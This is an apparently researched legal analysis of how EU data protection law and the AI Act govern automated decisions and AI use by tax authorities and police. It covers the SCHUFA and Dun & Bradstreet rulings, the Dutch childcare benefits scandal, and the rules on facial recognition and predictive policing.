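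National legislatures also may not authorise profiling that breaches the GDPR's basic principles or lacks a lawful basis. Nor may they decide in advance how competing interests are balanced where the GDPR requires organisations and courts to do this case by case. The Court left it to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which had referred the case, to decide whether section 31 of the German Federal Data Protection Act met these requirements. The Wiesbaden court had already expressed serious doubts. If an authorising law does not meet the requirements, every fully automated decision that depends on it breaches Article 22.

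Section 35a in Germany, Article 40 in the Netherlands and section 28 in Sweden do not list these measures. A government could reply that other parts of its law supply them. In the Netherlands, for example, an objection leads to human review. The GDPR's wording gives some support to the opposite view, because it requires that the law authorising the decision "also lays down" the measures. *SCHUFA* does not settle this. Even if other parts of national law count, it is hard to find duties to control statistical error or prevent algorithmic discrimination in codes written for human officials.

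### What an authority must explain

In its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of February 2025 (C-203/22), about the refused mobile phone contract, the Court derived a right to an explanation from Article 15 of the GDPR, so that people know enough about how a decision was made to challenge it. The organisation must explain, in a way the person can understand, which of her data the system used and how, but it does not have to hand over its algorithm or describe every step of the calculation. For the housing applicant, it might be enough to learn that she would have qualified with an income 200 euros lower, or without a past claim that the office had recorded wrongly.

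Opaque models make this harder. Daly describes two kinds of tool for explaining them: "global" methods, which estimate how a model generally weighs its inputs, and "local" methods, which vary the inputs in one case to see what would change the result. Both reconstruct the model's reasoning afterwards from the outside, so they cannot reveal the "true" reason for a decision. Daly considers this tolerable because courts also infer the motives of employers and officials from indirect evidence. The comparison is partly persuasive, but the Court asked for the procedure and principles *actually* applied, and an approximation can be wrong about those. An office can avoid the problem by using a simpler model.

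The case also concerned an Austrian law under which people generally had no right of access to their data if disclosure would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a regulator or court must resolve the conflict between access and secrecy case by case. Public authorities often buy their systems from private suppliers, and under this ruling they cannot refuse an explanation merely by citing a supplier's trade secrets.

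### The second right to an explanation, in the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The right applies even if an official makes the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the right depends on the high-risk category, it will have little practical effect before December 2027.

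Under Article 86(2) of the AI Act, the right to an explanation does not apply where EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, makes an exception or restriction. A legislature that wants to keep its fraud detection methods secret could therefore remove the right for those systems. Article 86(2) has no checklist like the one in Article 23(2) of the GDPR. The Charter's test of necessity and proportionality still applies, but someone would have to bring a case to enforce it.

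The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it (Article 86(3)). After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the GDPR entitles people who face a solely automated decision to an explanation, so Article 86 matters mainly where an official is involved. An office that avoids Article 22 GDPR by arguing that its staff take the decisions has to give an explanation under Article 86 if its system counts as high-risk AI. Someone refused by an official who relied on a fixed formula has neither right, because the AI Act does not cover such formulas, and depends on the national duty to give reasons.

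### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule that organisations may take such decisions only in the three cases that are exceptions today. The wording on authorisation by law would stay the same, so the proposal would not in itself let a benefit office automate more than it can now.

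The main change concerns contracts. Regulators interpret the current exception strictly, so automation is not "necessary" for a contract if a less intrusive method would work. A bank whose staff could assess a loan application will struggle to meet that test. Under the proposal, the bank could automate the decision even if a person could make it.

Business groups welcomed this, and they have a point. A human could take almost any decision, so on a very strict reading the contract exception would cover almost nothing. The new structure could also make the article easier to understand, since the present text seems to give people a right that they must invoke, although the Court treats it as a prohibition.

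Opponents think the proposal would weaken the safeguard. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* counts Article 22 among the GDPR's key protections against harmful automated decisions. Courts read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. It is less clear that they would read a list of permitted cases the same way, though the words "only where" in the proposal would limit that risk. The contract change would have more practical effect, because it would no longer matter whether a company needs to automate the decision. The United Kingdom has gone further since leaving the EU. A 2025 act generally allows solely automated decisions with safeguards and keeps strict conditions only for those based on sensitive data.

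The member states did not accept the new structure. In April 2026 the presidency, the government that chairs the Council's meetings, explained its revised draft in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). At the request of several governments, the draft kept the prohibition with limited exceptions. It dealt with contracts only in recital 38, under which automation can be necessary even if a person could take the decision. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticises the Council for moving reforms into recitals and regulators' guidance, which lack the binding force of articles. A court could still use the recital to interpret "necessary" more loosely, though its lack of binding force may reassure defenders of the present Article 22.

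The member states' ambassadors agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October, two weeks after discussing an earlier version without adopting it (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes GDPR changes on personal data, AI training, sensitive data and biometric checks, but none to Article 22. The April compromise has therefore probably survived.

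The European Parliament is further behind. In June, a joint draft from its civil liberties and industry committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the whole package. The privacy group noyb rated 248 of the amendments from the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, as weakening privacy, as Rijo reports. In November, the French human rights league LDH joined a broad coalition in calling on legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification (*Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026). By early December, divisions within the European People's Party had paused the talks in Parliament, according to *Digital Omnibus*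 by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. It now looks doubtful that Parliament will adopt a position by February, and negotiations with the Council cannot start until it does.

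## Which safeguards apply when tax authorities use AI?

The GDPR covers most of what tax authorities do, although national laws limit taxpayers' rights under it. The AI Act's high-risk duties mostly do not apply to them. Tax authorities were automating decisions long before the AI Act was proposed, and few public bodies hold as much data about as many people.

### What tax authorities use AI for

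Employers, banks, online marketplaces and foreign tax offices all send records to tax authorities, far more than their staff could read. Software helps with five tasks:

- **Data matching** compares records from different sources and looks for gaps. France has used machine learning to trace the outlines of buildings in aerial photographs and compare them with the tax register, as Daly describes. Greece searches satellite images for undeclared buildings and swimming pools, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Used Most in Tax Administrations for Evasion, Fraud Detection* (2025).
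- **Web scraping** copies information from websites, such as adverts for holiday flats. The Dutch tax administration was using a scraper called XENON as early as 2004.
- **Risk scoring** estimates how likely a taxpayer is to have paid too little, from features such as trade, size and earnings.
- **Audit selection** turns the scores into a list of people or firms for officials to examine.
- **Automated assessment** calculates the tax and issues the bill without an official.

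A scoring model usually learns from past audits which features distinguish faulty returns from correct ones, then uses them to score each new return. Someone has to choose the score above which officials step in. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest taxpayers. Nezhad Nisi, Daly and Dechesne (2025), in *Ethics in AI Use for Tax Administration*, point out that a false alarm can expose an innocent person to the state's coercive powers. Past audits are also a skewed sample. If officials audited mainly restaurants, the data will contain few errors from other trades.

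The most detailed count of tax authorities' AI systems in the EU appears to be that of David Hadwick, a tax researcher at the University of Antwerp. His *Error 404* (2023) found at least 70 systems in 18 member states from public sources alone. The university's online tracker, *EU Overview*, also listed 18 states in 2024. The OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025), which covers 58 jurisdictions, many of them outside the EU, reports that the share of tax administrations using AI rose from 9% in 2016 to 69% in 2023. Uptake is strongest in detecting fraud and evasion, according to the OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026).

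These figures overstate how mature tax AI is, because an administration with one small tool counts as a user. *Artificial Intelligence in European Union Tax Administrations* (2026) compares how far all 27 member states have built AI into their operations and finds that most are still experimenting or running pilots.

### Why most tax AI is not high-risk

Suppose a software company wants to sell a risk-scoring tool to a tax office. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III is exhaustive, so a tool that fits none of its entries escapes the high-risk duties, however much harm it could do. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) show how the Commission reads the entries, although they do not bind the courts. The company would work through the list like this:

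1. **Look for a tax category.** Annex III has eight areas, from biometrics to the justice system. Taxation is not one of them.
2. **Try law enforcement.** Point 6 includes AI that profiles people to detect or investigate crimes, but only if a law enforcement authority uses it or someone uses it on that authority's behalf. Recital 59 adds that systems meant specifically for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities do not belong in this category. Checking whether a tax return is correct is an administrative task.
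3. **Try public benefits.** Point 5(a) covers systems that evaluate whether people qualify for essential benefits, or that grant, reduce or reclaim them. A tax remission is not such a benefit in the European Commission's view, even if it helps the recipient financially.
4. **Try credit scoring.** Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate whether people are creditworthy, which the Commission takes to mean able and willing to meet their contractual obligations. A tax debt does not arise from a contract. The entry also excepts systems that mainly detect financial fraud.

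Tax scoring hardly fits the credit entry, so that entry's fraud exception matters less here than it seems to. Point 5(a), on benefits, has no fraud exception.

The company can therefore sell its tool without testing the training data for bias under Article 10 or building in the required human oversight. It does not have to register the tool either, since that duty covers only systems on the list. The tax office does not have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, and the taxpayer has no right to an explanation under Article 86. The Act's bans, including the one on social scoring, and its transparency rules for chatbots still apply.

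Recital 59 of the AI Act only keeps the administrative systems of tax and customs authorities out of the law enforcement category. A tax office that uses AI to recruit staff or to recognise faces in its lobby can still have a high-risk system under other entries. Owens, Stern and colleagues, in *AI Governance and Taxpayers' Rights in a Digital Age*, therefore overstate the gap when they describe the Act as stating that systems used by these authorities should not count as high-risk. Rizzo and Hassan (2024) say more cautiously that the Act seems to place tax AI in a lower risk class.

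Point 6 also applies to a tax office when it investigates tax crimes. The European Commission looks at what an authority is doing, whatever its name, so point 6 can cover some of an office's work and not the rest. "Criminal offence" also has its own meaning in EU law, so national labels do not settle whether an offence is criminal. The courts look at how national law classifies the offence, what kind of rule the person broke and how severe the penalty is. In 2013 the Court of Justice applied these criteria to Hans Åkerberg Fransson, a Swedish fisherman who had already paid tax surcharges when prosecutors charged him over the same false returns. It left the national court to decide whether the surcharges were criminal. An AI tool used to impose a surcharge might therefore fall under point 6 even if national law calls the surcharge administrative, though the guidelines exclude administrative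 offences and do not discuss surcharges.

### Should tax enforcement have its own category?

Hadwick instead proposes dividing tax authorities' AI systems into coercive and non-coercive ones. Non-coercive systems, such as chatbots and software that rewords reminder letters so that people pay sooner, use little personal data. Chatbots can reportedly cut the questions reaching officials by up to 90%. Coercive systems collect data for enforcement or choose whom to audit, and he thinks these should count as high-risk.

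His main argument concerns timing. Intent usually separates a tax crime from an administrative offence, but a scoring model cannot detect intent because it only compares what someone declared with what similar people earn. Tax offices run the same model on everyone during the audit phase, before anyone knows whether a gap is a mistake or fraud. By the time an official classifies the offence, the model has already done whatever harm it will do. Most of the high-risk duties, however, apply before a system goes into use, when its developer cannot know which results will end up in a criminal court.

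Hadwick adds that member states define tax crimes differently, so the same tool could be high-risk in one country and not in another. The EU-wide meaning of "criminal offence" only partly solves this problem. He also sees a conflict with the Law Enforcement Directive (LED), under which he regards tax officials as a competent authority. That point is weak because the Court of Justice had already ruled in 2022 that the LED does not cover tax offices when they collect data for ordinary tax purposes.

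There are several reasons for leaving tax out. Recital 59 justifies the law enforcement category by police powers to watch, arrest and detain people, which most taxpayers do not face in an audit. A wrong assessment is also easier to correct than a wrongful arrest, since the taxpayer can object and get the money back with interest. Many tax models score companies, which most Annex III entries do not protect. Better scoring can also spare honest people unnecessary audits. *Artificial Intelligence in European Union Tax Administrations* cites research on Bulgaria, whose revenue agency audited about 15,000 returns a month in 2016–2017 because it had classed them as high-risk. The researchers' model suggested that closer to 500 were truly high-risk, and possibly as few as 100.

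Secrecy is a weaker reason for the exemption. Tax offices fear that people who know how the scoring works will adapt to it. The police have the same worry, and the Act addresses it by letting them register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database, an arrangement that could also work for tax offices.

The argument about remedies depends on the taxpayer being able to wait. A firm with a good accountant usually can, but for someone on a low income, an audit that freezes a refund for a year may do damage that later interest does not repair. Hadwick's distinction seems easier to apply than the one in recital 59, because a developer knows from the start whether its product answers questions or picks audit targets. He argued for it when criticising drafts of the Act, and again in *Slipping Through the Cracks* (2024). Lawmakers kept the distinction between administrative and criminal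 work, so any change is now a matter for a future revision of Annex III.

Nezhad Nisi and colleagues doubt that the AI Act, the GDPR and the European Convention on Human Rights, even together, deal adequately with the risks, and propose guidelines for tax authorities. Owens and colleagues suggest checklists for now and a new governance framework in the long run. Taxpayers could not rely on guidelines or checklists in court.

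### What taxpayers may not find out

Outside criminal investigations, tax offices must comply with the GDPR unless legislation limits it. Article 23(1)(e) lists taxation among the interests that can justify a limit, provided that the legislation meets the requirements in Article 23(2).

Germany uses this power in sections 32a to 32c of its Fiscal Code, which limit the tax office's duty to tell people when it reuses their data or obtains data about them from others, and people's right of access to their files. The office may withhold this information if disclosing it would endanger its work and its interest outweighs the taxpayer's. The Code's examples include disclosures that might help someone hide facts or match their declarations to what the office already knows, and disclosures that might reveal how its risk management system works. If the office refuses access, the taxpayer can generally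 require it to give the information to the Federal Data Protection Commissioner, who may not pass on anything that shows how much the office knows.

Section 88(5) covers the risk management systems themselves. Tax offices may use them to decide which returns need a closer look, and may not publish details if that could endanger equal and lawful taxation. In exchange, the law sets four conditions:

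- The system must also pick a sufficient number of cases at random for a full check.
- Officials must examine the cases that it flags.
- Officials must be able to select other cases themselves.
- The authorities must regularly review whether the system achieves its aims.

The random sample is a safeguard because it lets the office compare flagged returns with ordinary ones and notice if the system is missing fraud or flagging the wrong people. However, the Code does not require anyone to check for discrimination, and a system can meet its revenue targets while treating one group unfairly.

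Under section 155(4), the office may assess a return that raises no flag entirely by computer, unless there is cause for an official to deal with the case, such as an explanation the taxpayer has written in a free-text field. Such an assessment is a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, but the law authorises it, and an official reviews the case if the taxpayer objects. It carries less risk than the scoring because it mostly applies fixed tax rules to figures that the taxpayer or her employer supplied. It is less clear whether the flag itself counts as an automated decision. The flag only triggers a check, but after *SCHUFA* the answer would depend on its effects and on how heavily officials rely on it.

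Since its budget act for 2020, France has allowed its tax and customs authorities to scrape, as an experiment, what users of online platforms make public about themselves, to find offences such as undeclared businesses, smuggled tobacco and false claims to live abroad. The act forbids facial recognition. The authorities must delete sensitive data within five working days, and a person must assess each case before they open proceedings. Users lose their right under the GDPR to object to the collection.

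The Constitutional Council upheld most of the scheme in December 2019, but struck out its use against people who had ignored a formal demand to file a return, since the tax office already knew about them. In the budget act for 2024, Parliament extended the three-year experiment by two years, added understated income to the list of targets, and let the authorities collect content that a visitor can see only after registering with a platform. Parliament therefore widened the power during a trial that should have helped it decide whether to keep the power at all.

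### What the courts have required

The Court of Justice has not exempted tax authorities from data protection law, but it has allowed them to collect a great deal of data. Its three main judgments concern who must authorise the processing, whom an authority may put on a list, and how much data it may demand.

Smaranda Bara and other self-employed Romanians received demands for unpaid health contributions after the tax office had passed their income data to the health insurance fund. Neither agency had told them about the transfer. The agencies relied on an agreement between themselves that they had not officially published. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that this agreement could not set aside the duty to inform people, because only legislation can restrict that duty.

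Peter Puškár learned he was on a list of 1,227 people whom the Slovak tax authorities suspected of posing as company directors for others. The Court ruled in 2017 that tax authorities may draw up such a list without consent if the law gives them the task, the list is necessary for it, and there are sufficient grounds to suspect each person on the list. The last condition would be hard to meet with a risk score alone, since a score shows only that someone resembles past offenders.

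In *SS SIA* (2022), the Latvian tax office wanted a website to send it a monthly file on car adverts, including chassis numbers and sellers' phone numbers, with no end date. The Court held that the office could do this only if it showed that it needed the data for a specific purpose and had kept the amount to a minimum. It could not collect data in a general and undifferentiated way. The French scraping scheme may be open to challenge under this ruling because it gathers content first and sorts it afterwards. France can reply that its scheme is governed by a law with deletion deadlines, while the Latvian office had a broad power to ask for information.

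National courts have gone further and ruled on AI systems themselves. The Dutch system SyRI linked data from the tax administration, benefit agencies and municipalities to find people likely to be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The law allowed 17 categories of data, from income and debts to housing. The government used SyRI in a few poor neighbourhoods and kept the risk indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour. Civil rights groups, a trade union and two writers sued. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud justified some intrusion, but held that the SyRI law breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because neither the public nor the court could check how the model worked or rule out that it singled out people for being poor or having a migration background.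 The court did not need to decide whether SyRI breached Article 22 of the GDPR, and the government did not appeal.

The Slovak Constitutional Court followed in 2021 with a ruling on eKasa, a system that connects shop tills to the tax authority and reports every receipt. The court objected to the collection of data that could identify customers, and also considered the use of the data to score businesses. According to Hadwick, it found that machine learning increases surveillance so much that the legislature must provide a specific framework with tailored safeguards. It asked for transparency, ways for affected people to defend themselves, and independent supervision of the system as a whole. These safeguards resemble the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which do not cover such a system. However, Hadwick reports that most EU tax administrations were still using coercive systems without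 a specific legal basis in 2023.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working Dutch parents can claim a childcare allowance, which the state pays in advance each month. A department of the tax administration runs the scheme. From 2013 it used a risk classification model trained on applications that officials had earlier found correct or incorrect. The model regularly scored new applications and changes to existing ones, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. The officials did not learn why an application had scored high.

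One of the indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. Applicants without it got higher risk scores, so they faced more checks than Dutch parents whose claims were otherwise the same. If a check found that a parent could not prove she had paid her own share of the costs, or that a signature was missing, the office could reclaim the whole year's allowance. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. The office also refused repayment plans to many parents it judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

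According to Hadwick, the demands averaged 35,000 euros and reached as much as 250,000. Some families lost their homes, and child protection services removed some children from their parents. In 2023 Hadwick put the number of victims at about 40,000 and the possible cost of compensation at 5.5 billion euros. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

It is less clear how much of this the model caused. Hadwick writes that the model could stop payments and demand the money back without any human input. The Dutch data protection authority, which investigated the scheme, instead described a system that selected applications for officials to handle. Many victims also came to the office's attention through a fraud team that investigated whole childminding agencies and treated all their clients as suspects. The model therefore determined who faced scrutiny in only some of the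 cases. What happened next depended on the law and how officials and judges interpreted it, so parents selected by a fairer model would still have faced the same consequences.

The regulator found that the tax administration had not needed nationality to assess the risk, and that using it was discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the administration still held data on the second nationality of 1.4 million Dutch people, years after it should have deleted the data. The regulator fined the administration 2.75 million euros in December 2021, and another 3.7 million euros in April 2022 for a separate blacklist of more than 270,000 people recorded as possible fraudsters, often without good grounds.

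Data protection law applied to the tax administration in these cases, with no exemption, and the regulator enforced it. But the regulator began investigating only after journalists and members of parliament had exposed the affair, and by then the model had been in use for years.

### Would the AI Act cover the Dutch model?

The Dutch system would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act, even though a tax office ran it. Point 5(a) of Annex III depends on what a system does, and family benefits are on the European Commission's list of essential benefits. In one of the Commission's examples, which is very close to the Dutch case, a system flags benefit applications with signs of fraud and an official then investigates. The Commission considers this high-risk because the flag can itself lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The Dutch model also profiled people, so its developer could not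 have used the exception for minor tasks in Article 6(3). Recital 59 would not help the tax office, because it only concerns the law enforcement category.

The tax administration would then have had to examine its training data for bias and record which groups the model might harm before using it. A nationality indicator would have been hard to overlook. But the administration would have checked its own compliance, and staff who saw nothing wrong with the indicator in 2013 might have approved it again. The Act would not have covered the rule that cost parents a whole year's allowance. A model like this that is already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027 may have until August 2030 to comply, unless its developer significantly changes its design.

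Whether the high-risk safeguards apply depends on how a country helps parents pay for childcare. The Netherlands sends parents an allowance, while Germany lets them deduct part of the cost from their taxable income. If a German tax office trained a similar model to look for false childcare claims, it would be checking a tax deduction, so on the Commission's reading the benefits entry would probably not apply. The office could then use the model without any of the high-risk safeguards.

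## Which safeguards apply when the police use AI?

When the police use AI, they must follow both the Law Enforcement Directive (LED), which applies instead of the GDPR in criminal matters, and the AI Act. Unlike most tax AI, many police tools are on the Act's high-risk list, including lie detectors and software that assesses how likely someone is to offend or how reliable a piece of evidence is. However, the Act also contains many exceptions for the police, most of which limit what the public can find out.

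### How the LED differs from the GDPR

If the police run footage of a burglary through face-matching software and it suggests the wrong man, his data protection rights depend on the national law that implements the Law Enforcement Directive (LED), whose minimum standards are lower than the GDPR's on most points.

| Safeguard | GDPR | LED |
|---|---|---|
| Solely automated decisions | Banned unless a contract, consent or a law allows them | Banned unless a law allows them |
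| Minimum safeguards for such decisions | Human intervention, a chance to state one's view and to contest the decision | Human intervention |
| Explanation of the logic | Part of the right of access | Not part of the right of access |
| Access through a regulator | Not provided for | Guaranteed if the police restrict access |
| Sensitive data | Banned, with a list of exceptions | Allowed only where strictly necessary |
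| Profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data | No express ban | Expressly banned |
| Fines | Up to 20 million euros or 4% of turnover, though states may spare public bodies | Left to each state |

Article 11 of the LED would prohibit an arrest based solely on the match, unless a law authorised it. In practice an officer decides whether to arrest someone, so the ban, read literally, seldom applies. The *SCHUFA* test of strong reliance comes from a GDPR case, but Article 11 is worded similarly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

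The man can ask the police whether they hold data about him, where the data came from and who has received them. He cannot use this right to learn how the software reached its result, because the LED does not contain the wording from which the Court of Justice derived the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The LED mentions an explanation as a safeguard for automated decisions only in a non-binding recital.

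States may let the police refuse access as far as this is necessary and proportionate, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation. The police must normally give written reasons, but may omit them if they would undermine the purpose of the refusal. In that case Article 17 lets the man ask the data protection authority to check the police's files for him. The authority must at least tell him that it has made all the necessary checks, but he may never learn whether the police hold anything about him.

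The LED is stricter than the GDPR in a few ways. As far as possible, the police must distinguish between data on suspects, convicted people, victims and witnesses, and between facts and personal assessments. They must also log who consults a database, a duty with no direct counterpart in the GDPR. An AI system's risk score is closer to an assessment than to a fact, so a force that records it as a fact risks breaching the directive.

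### Court rulings that tightened the LED

In 2023, the Court of Justice interpreted the strict-necessity test for sensitive data in Article 10 of the LED in a Bulgarian case (C-205/21). Prosecutors had accused a woman of taking part in tax fraud, and she refused to let the police photograph her, take her fingerprints or sample her DNA. Bulgarian law required this of everyone accused of an intentional offence that the state prosecutes. The Court held that the police may not collect such data systematically. They must show in each case that they need the data for a specific purpose and that no less intrusive method would do. In a follow-up judgment in 2024, it added that a judge cannot make this assessment in place of the police.

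The Court applied similar reasoning to storage in January 2024 (C-118/22). A Bulgarian man convicted of giving false testimony had served a suspended sentence and been legally rehabilitated, but the police intended to keep his fingerprints, photograph and DNA until he died. The Court held that a state may not store such data for life without regularly reviewing whether it still needs the data, and that people must be able to have their data erased once it is no longer needed. The ruling directly affects face matching, because a larger reference database exposes more people to a false match.

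In a third case, from Austria (C-548/21), customs officers found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel, and the police seized the recipient's phone and tried to unlock it without asking a prosecutor or judge. In October 2024, the Court held that the police may search phones even for less serious offences, but only if the law defines which offences justify a search. Except in urgent cases, a court or independent body must approve the search beforehand. The police must also tell the owner the grounds for the approval as soon as doing so no longer endangers the investigation. The same conditions would apply if the police used an AI tool to sort through the phone's contents.

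In the case on indirect access (C-333/22), a Belgian worker needed a security clearance to help set up an event in Brussels. The authorities refused it because he had taken part in ten demonstrations. He asked the police regulator to check his data, and it replied only that it had done so. In November 2023, the Court held that such a reply is a binding decision that he can challenge in court. The regulator must tell him more than the minimum wherever this would not harm the public interest, and the reviewing court must be able to see the evidence and the reasons.

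These cases limit what data a police force can put into an AI system and how long it can keep the data there, though none of them was about AI. The Court addressed AI more directly in a 2022 judgment on airline passenger data, which the police compare with databases and risk criteria to find terrorists and serious criminals. The Court ruled out self-learning systems that change the criteria without human review, and warned that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may be unable to challenge the result.

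All of this protection depends on someone going to court, but people rarely know what information the police hold about them. Regulators can act without a complaint. In 2021, Sweden's regulator fined the national police about 250,000 euros because officers had used Clearview AI, an American search engine for faces, without authorisation.

### Predicting crime

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of their personality. The Act's recitals list nationality, number of children, debts and type of car among the characteristics such a system might use. The ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

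The AI Act bans tools that predict whether a person will commit a crime based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. A tool that scores everyone in a town by age, address and debt is therefore prohibited. If the same tool also uses reports of each person's past offences, it is probably not prohibited, though it would be high-risk. *Automating Authority*, by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch, describes the ban more broadly, saying that the police may not run such tools on large datasets to single people out but may use them on people they have already singled out.

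The ban also leaves out tools that predict where crime will happen, unless they are used to score individuals. When these tools are trained on past police records, they send officers back to the areas they already patrol most, where they will record more crime. The ban does not cover administrative offences either. According to Statewatch, the European Data Protection Supervisor considers this omission unconvincing in light of EU case law.

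Two other bans in the Act are weaker for the police. The ban on using AI to infer people's emotions covers employers and schools but not the police. The Supervisor objected that the reason for the ban, an imbalance of power, applies even more strongly to the police. The Act also bans systems that infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, but a confusing clause in the same provision refers to "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The clause could mean that the police are exempt, or only that they may sort photographs they hold lawfully, for instance by hair colour. Statewatch thinks the Spanish version supports the wider exemption. The Supervisor has warned against reading the clause as a general exemption, and EU courts' strict interpretation of exceptions supports that view.

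### Live facial recognition

The police may use live facial recognition in public only for the three purposes in Article 5(1)(h), such as finding a missing child or a murder suspect. When they are looking for a suspect, the offence must be on the Act's list and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country. They must then follow this procedure:

1. **National law.** The state must already have passed the law that Article 5(5) requires. That law must say who approves each use, and may set stricter limits than the Act.
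2. **Preparation.** The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. In urgent cases they may register it later.
3. **Approval.** A court or independent administrative authority must be satisfied, on objective evidence or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate. It must limit the time, the place and the people whom the police may look for.
4. **Urgency.** If the police cannot wait, they may start first and apply within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.
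5. **Reporting.** The police must notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use. The Commission publishes annual figures, without sensitive operational details.

The police may not take a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based on the system's output alone, and two people must normally confirm a match. These rules are stricter than those the LED imposes on almost any other police tool, but they do not limit how many passers-by the cameras scan. To find one suspect at a railway station, the system must measure every face that passes. The third purpose at least requires a named crime, but a "genuine and foreseeable" threat of a terrorist attack could last for months, and the Act sets no maximum duration. As Statewatch points out, the Act also does not define a single "use", so one approval might cover a weekend or a whole season of football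 matches.

### Searching recorded footage

If the police search a recording instead, Article 26(10) applies. The Act treats a search as live if it happens without significant delay, so the police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. Beyond that, the rules are much looser:

- The search may concern any criminal offence, however minor.
- The police may apply for approval up to 48 hours after starting, even if the case is not urgent.
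- An administrative authority may give the approval, and the article does not require it to be independent. Courts must be able to review its decision.
- The police need no approval to identify a potential suspect for the first time, if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence.

The last exception covers the most common use. When a camera has filmed a burglar and the police want a name, they can run the search without approval. They need approval mainly when they want to trace the movements of someone who is already a suspect or has been convicted.

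*The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), published by the digital rights network EDRi and written by its Slovenian affiliate Danes je nov dan, criticises these rules. It calls the distinction between live and later searches arbitrary, and says that the police could identify protesters from recordings even if nobody suspected them of a crime. The first point is strong, because a person who fears being identified at a protest has the same reason to stay at home whether the search happens that day or a week later. The second goes too far, because Article 26(10) bans untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a proceeding, a real threat of an offence or a particular missing person. But the link can be weak, since someone usually commits some minor offence at a large protest.

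The approval requirement in Article 26(10) takes effect with the other high-risk duties in December 2027. A police force that already owns face-matching software may not need approval until August 2030, because of the legacy clause for public authorities in the *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Until the requirement applies to a force, the LED's test of strict necessity and national law still do.

### What the public does not learn

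Most public authorities must register their high-risk systems in an EU database that anyone can read. Under Article 49(4), police, migration and border authorities use a secure section that only the Commission and the supervisory authorities can see. Entries in this section may also leave out what data a system uses, how it works, and the summaries of impact assessments.

Deployers must normally tell people when a high-risk system affects them. For the police, the AI Act refers to the Law Enforcement Directive (LED), which allows them to delay, restrict or omit this information. Article 50, in force since August 2026, requires chatbots to be recognisable as AI and generated images to be marked, but makes exceptions for systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime. For example, a detective could use a chatbot to pose as a buyer on an illegal market. The chatbot exception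 requires "appropriate safeguards", which the Act does not define, and it does not cover chatbots that the public can use to report crimes.

The police may test an unfinished high-risk system on people without their consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. The supervisory authority must approve the test plan. The test may normally last up to six months and must not harm anyone, and the police must delete the personal data afterwards. If the police develop a system in a regulatory sandbox, they do not have to publish the summary required of other developers.

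Under Article 78(3), a police force that builds its own high-risk system keeps the technical documentation on its premises. Staff of the supervisory authority who have security clearance can see it immediately on request or obtain a copy. Authorities must also consult the force before they share confidential information about its system with each other. Statewatch concludes that this gives the police control over their supervisors' access, but that overstates it, because the police have no veto and must hand over the documentation at once. The clearance requirement is more likely to be the practical obstacle, since a small regulator may have few staff who hold clearance and also understand machine learning.

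### The case for secrecy and speed

The police lobbied for many of these exceptions. The European Police Chiefs Convention, a meeting of the heads of Europe's police forces, publicly asked for them in May 2022. Less publicly, a group of senior officers called the European Clearing Board lobbied national governments. In a document obtained by Statewatch, the group took credit for "important changes" in the governments' position, including on publishing the AI systems that the police use.

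Like tax offices, the police argue that they need secrecy because people adapt to what they know. A gang that knows a force can match voices but not faces will stop using the telephone. A public register entry could also help attackers manipulate a system, for example by feeding it false data. Speed matters too, because an abduction may be over long before a judge has read an application.

Statewatch accepts that the police may keep the details of particular investigations secret, but argues that the public should know what methods the police have available so that it can debate them. It points to the United States, where police have concealed their use of facial recognition from defendants, who therefore could not contest the evidence. It also doubts that any existing AI system could deal with the emergencies described in the Act.

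The police are right that they sometimes need to act quickly. Matching a missing child's photograph against station cameras is an ordinary use of existing technology, so an emergency exception has a real purpose, and the duty to apply for authorisation within 24 hours keeps it under control. The 48-hour limit for recorded footage is harder to justify, because the recording will not disappear while a judge decides.

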